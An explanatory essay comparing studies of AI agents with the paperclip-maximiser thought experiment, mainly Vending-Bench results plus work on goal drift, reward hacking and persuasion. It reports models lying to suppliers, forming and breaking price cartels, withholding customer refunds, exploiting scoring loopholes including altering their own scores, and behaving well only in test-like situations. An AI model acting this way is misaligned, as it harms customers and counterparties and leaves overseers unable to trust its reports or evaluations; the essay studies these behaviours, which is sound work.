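Early models were erratic. In the original version, described in Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the machine well in its best run, but in its shortest run it could not stock the machine. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, warned imaginary executives of a "critical business failure", and announced that the business had closed. When it found that it was still being charged the daily fee, it sent an emergency email about "unauthorized fees".

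Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) compared the earnings and conduct of newer models. Some of its findings come from the "arena", a version in which several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another, but each model's score depends only on its own balance.

| Model | Average balance after a year alone | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
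| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate deliveries, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

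Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it when it wrote, or if its reasoning showed that it had invented the number on purpose.

Some of the lies were carefully constructed. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79, so it claimed to have paid 95 cents for a can of Coca-Cola that had cost about $1.20. It told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these prices "for months", though it had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks. It also said the distributor had just closed because the owner had retired, which made the prices hard for the new supplier to check.

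In another run, the same model was paying $1.35 a can for soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discounted price it had asked for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the false price, which saved the model 35 cents a can. The lie drew on knowledge of what buyers say to sellers and of how sellers will often cut a price to win a customer from a competitor.

A profit maximiser would lie whenever it expected to gain by it, and would otherwise be honest. The table doesn't show whether lying increased profits. GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, but it may be better at choosing stock and setting prices. To separate the effect of honesty from that of skill, researchers would have to run the same model many times, allowing it to lie in some runs and preventing it from lying in others.

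### Rivals and customers

In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in the arena together. The models wrote to one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). According to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

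Charging one cent less than its rivals can nearly triple a machine's profit. Suppose that 300 people buy a drink each day and always choose the cheapest machine. If all three machines charge $2.15, each sells 100 drinks and makes a profit of $65. If one machine charges $2.14, it sells all 300 and makes $192. To see this opportunity, Sol had to predict that its rivals would keep their word and that shoppers would notice a one-cent difference.

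Breaking a deal also loses money later, because the others will stop cooperating. Suppose a price war then cuts each machine's profit to $10 a day. Compared with keeping the deal, the cheat earns $127 more on the first day but $55 less on every later day, so cheating is profitable only if at most two days of trading remain afterwards. A maximiser would keep the agreement until near the end of the year, unless it expected its rivals to forgive it or to cheat first.

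Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. It later proposed price floors anyway, and suggested that the machines divide the products between them.

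Opus 5 also treated customers badly. It paid them a total of $8.54 in refunds over six arena runs. In one run it reasoned that ignoring their emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won, though the refunds may have had nothing to do with its success.

An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already used its knowledge of the market against its competitors. Futurism reported in February 2026 that it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also deliberately sent rivals to expensive suppliers, then denied this several simulated months later. When competitors badly needed stock, it sold them KitKats and Snickers at a large markup.

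Claude Fable 5 went further in its planning. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model noticed it could become a competitor's wholesaler and lock him "into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. The samples are small, and if the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this wide would still appear about one time in ten.

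### Why the models hold back

Most of the models refused to do some things that might have made them money. Fable 5 lied and colluded, but it would not commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. A paperclip maximiser would refuse only if it expected fraud to lead to fewer paperclips, so whether the model differs from one here depends on why it refused.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model seemed to decline unethical actions for fear of the consequences. It once skipped an agreement because it was "risky and probably against the rules". Another time it considered whether anyone would report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. It also threatened a rival with a price war. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 had turned down collusion, writing that ethics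 and integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

Opus 4.8 reasoned about getting caught, as one would expect of a maximiser, while Sonnet 4.5 gave reasons one would not expect of a maximiser, if those were its real reasons. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits may depend on how easy an offence is to detect rather than how much harm it would do, since quiet price-fixing is harder to spot than fraud. It also warns against reading too much into one evaluation. Another possible explanation is that the model's training text and later training condemn fraud more plainly than hard bargaining.

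Opus 4.8 was calculating but not shrewd. It sent fraudulent wholesalers roughly thirty times as much money as Claude Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it spent over $9,000 on an overpriced "membership". A model can be capable of frightening a competitor and still fall for a scam, whereas the machine in the thought experiment understands people perfectly in every role.

### When the model knows it is a test

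Many of these models suspected they were in a simulation. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered passing off a price agreement as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It also reasoned that it could skip a customer's refund because customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

People disagree about how much such behaviour reveals. Some think it reveals little because at least one version of the instructions told the model to do whatever it took to increase its balance, and because an honest person may bluff in a board game where everyone expects bluffing. Others reply that a model with its own ethical standards should keep to them whatever the instructions are. The comparison with a game also depends on the model being right that the shop is simulated. If it were wrong, real customers would go without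 their refunds.

By November 2026 a model could recognise the test it was taking. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the paper about the test that each product had a reference price, a basic level of sales and a measure of how far sales would fall if the price rose. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It was partly right, because the designers do make suppliers cheat and fail.

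This knowledge doesn't seem to have helped. Fable 5.2 placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished twelfth. It may have traded badly for unrelated reasons. Still, while free information never lowers what an ideal maximiser expects to earn, a real agent can become so preoccupied with what it knows that it neglects the shop.

### Real customers

Simulated shoppers follow rules that a programmer wrote, so success with them is limited evidence about people. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tested agents in the real economy. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses at the end of November 2026. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and a website, and the agents had to make a profit without human help.

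The models used their knowledge of human customs to choose what to sell. One business was called Santa Picked Up, and another Same Day Funeral Programs. The second idea depends on knowing that families hand out printed programmes at funerals and often need them quickly. It treats a bereavement as a sales opportunity, but human printers do the same, and families may be grateful for the service.

All 15 businesses lost money. Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503. The top-ranked model, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing and lost an average of $89 per business. A pure profit maximiser that expected every venture to fail would have spent nothing and broken even, a better result than any of the three models achieved.

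The businesses ran for only 77 hours, which is very little time for an unknown shop to find customers. The rules also banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds, so the agents had less room to mistreat anyone than they had in the arena. Their lack of commercial success is therefore weak evidence of what the models would do if cheating were easy and profitable.

In one simulation, knowledge of people did not make up for poor stock control. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five language-model agents on a simulated network of vending machines, where goods in the warehouse can't be sold until someone pays for a visit to restock a machine. Four of the five did worse than a simple program that knew nothing about people and reordered goods according to fixed rules.

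### Do agents keep the goal they are given?

A paperclip maximiser changes its goal only if doing so leads to more paperclips. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested how firmly language models hold on to an assigned goal. Each model managed a simulated investment fund, with instructions to pursue a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. News reports and emails from clients and staff then pushed the model towards a competing goal, such as profit, without ordering it to switch.

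The researchers measured how far the model's investments moved away from its goal:

drift = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ_b is the share of its budget that the model invests in line with its goal without pressure, and φ_e is the share under pressure. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the drift is 0.2. If the share rises, the drift counts as zero.

All four models drifted from their assigned goals. When their instructions simply told them to maximise profits, pressure to cut emissions led to drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93. With the goals reversed, the scores were between 0.25 and 0.37. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from profit. Both scored above 0.9, meaning each ended up investing less than a tenth of its budget in line with its assigned goal. Arike and colleagues could not tell whether the models preferred low emissions or whether the messages urging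 them to cut emissions were more persuasive.

The most effective messages appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, the values that developers train into their assistants. An email explaining how the model could help pension funds by pursuing profit worked better than a blunt demand. A paperclip maximiser would treat the same email as information about pensioners. It might use that information to write them a more reassuring reply, but it would change which shares it bought only if that led to more paperclips.

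When the researchers added a few words to the instructions, saying that profit was the model's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions completely, drift fell sharply. The same happened with the goals reversed. Instructions alone can therefore make a language model behave somewhat more like a maximiser.

The researchers also tested whether the models would come to treat a means as an end. They told the models to pursue profit for a while, as a step towards lowering emissions later, then checked whether the models returned to the original goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 simulated quarters of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the original goal after 16 quarters. The models were generally worse at selling the polluting shares they already owned than at choosing new shares.

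Copying earlier behaviour seems to explain more of this drift than forgetting does. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with filler of the same length, most models drifted much less. When they instead replaced the models' own earlier messages with random text, drift grew with the number of such messages, which suggests that the models were repeating what they had done before. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence only suggestive.

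These models date from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so well at returning to its original goal that the researchers advise against using the test to compare newer models. They also studied only goals that came from instructions. Such goals are easy to replace, since the same model would have managed the fund for profit or for the climate, depending on its instructions.

### Goals that come from feedback and training

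Feedback on its performance can also make an agent more ruthless. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) describes a GPT-4 agent that wrote Twitter posts and revised them over repeated rounds to get more engagement. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic, because the agent used more vitriolic language. The researchers had not asked for hostile posts, but GPT-4 had been trained on enough human argument to write posts that make people respond.

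Telling GPT-4 to avoid toxic posts did not stop this. When four such agents competed, both engagement and toxicity rose, and in a similar experiment with the Claude 3 models, the effect was stronger in larger models. An automatic classifier judged the toxicity, and a second classifier gave similar results. Pan calls the effect "in-context reward hacking" because the agent learns to pursue a score in ways that make other things worse while it is in use, without further training.

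Training can have the same effect more permanently. Pan's *Machiavelli* benchmark consists of text adventure games in which the player reads a scene, picks an action from a list and earns points for achievements. An agent trained with reinforcement learning to earn as many points as possible behaved less morally and sought more power than one that chose at random. Some of the games, though, award points for wrongdoing itself. In *Cliffhanger: Challenger of Tomorrow*, for example, killing a character called Renfrew is an achievement.

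A language-model agent in the same game recognised which action would kill him but gave up the points because it was instructed to behave ethically. A true points maximiser would have treated that instruction only as information about what somebody else wanted.

Language models can learn to exploit a faulty score too. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, used four small environments, each with a loophole, and found that models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to. Some claimed to be right more often than they should have, some copied text that an automatic measure would score highly, and some altered their own score when they could reach it. Others learned to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests.

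This last trick is the closest to the paperclip maximiser's early behaviour, when it acts well because people are watching. It requires some knowledge of what overseers want to see and when they are likely to look. Ordinary performance scores can fail to reveal it, because they sometimes stayed the same or improved while the trick became more common. The tricks also spread when one model learned from another's answers, and some were harder to remove if a model had learned them through reinforcement learning. But they carried over to other tasks only in limited ways, so learning to fool one scorer did not give a model a general plan for getting high scores.

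### An obsession without a plan

A model can keep bringing up a trivial subject without pursuing any goal. In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its model in which researchers had strengthened a feature related to the Golden Gate Bridge. It brought up the bridge in conversations about almost anything.

Pan later used two different methods of adjusting a small open model's internal activity to make it "love the Golden Gate Bridge". One method left the model more fluent than the other did. Both experiments changed what the model talked about, but neither gave it a goal to pursue.

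Golden Gate Claude had a trivial subject but used none of its knowledge of people to promote it. A maximiser whose goal was to produce as many mentions of the bridge as possible would use that knowledge. It would predict that people soon tire of an assistant that brings up the bridge when they ask about dinner, so it would help them cook, earn their trust and become popular. It might not mention the bridge at all until it controlled enough computers to mention it endlessly.

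### How persuasive are they?

The machine in the thought experiment can talk almost anyone into almost anything. Real systems have become good at persuasion, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that they are more persuasive than skilled people in written conversation. Work it cites found that dialogues with AI can lastingly reduce belief in conspiracy theories and persuade people to take political action.

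An AI that persuades better than an expert may still change few minds. The same paper cites a set of 59 randomised experiments in which political advertising had small effects, whatever the message and whoever received it. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues also found in 2024 that larger language models brought diminishing returns when they wrote single political messages, a result cited in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). A town council that has heard every argument about its shrine might be as hard to persuade as the people in these studies.

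We also can't infer a system's goals from its skill at persuasion. A model that can argue people out of a conspiracy theory could presumably argue others into one, depending on who writes its instructions. Opus 5.5's false soda price is a much smaller feat of persuasion, but it is closer to what a paperclip maximiser would do, because the model itself chose to deceive someone to reach a narrow goal.

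None of the systems in these studies fully matched the paperclip maximiser. Opus 5 exploited rivals and customers for money, but only within a game lasting one simulated year, and it broke deals that a careful maximiser might have kept. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to an assigned goal very reliably but abandoned a weakly worded one when emails made moral appeals. The most persuasive systems argued for positions that people had given them.

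A real paperclip maximiser might not stand out in any of these tests. If it expected honesty to earn the most, it would run its vending machine much as GPT-6 Astra did, pay refunds on time and never join a cartel. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to find out what each would do if it could cheat and was sure nobody would ever know, which is hard to arrange with a model that has read about the test.
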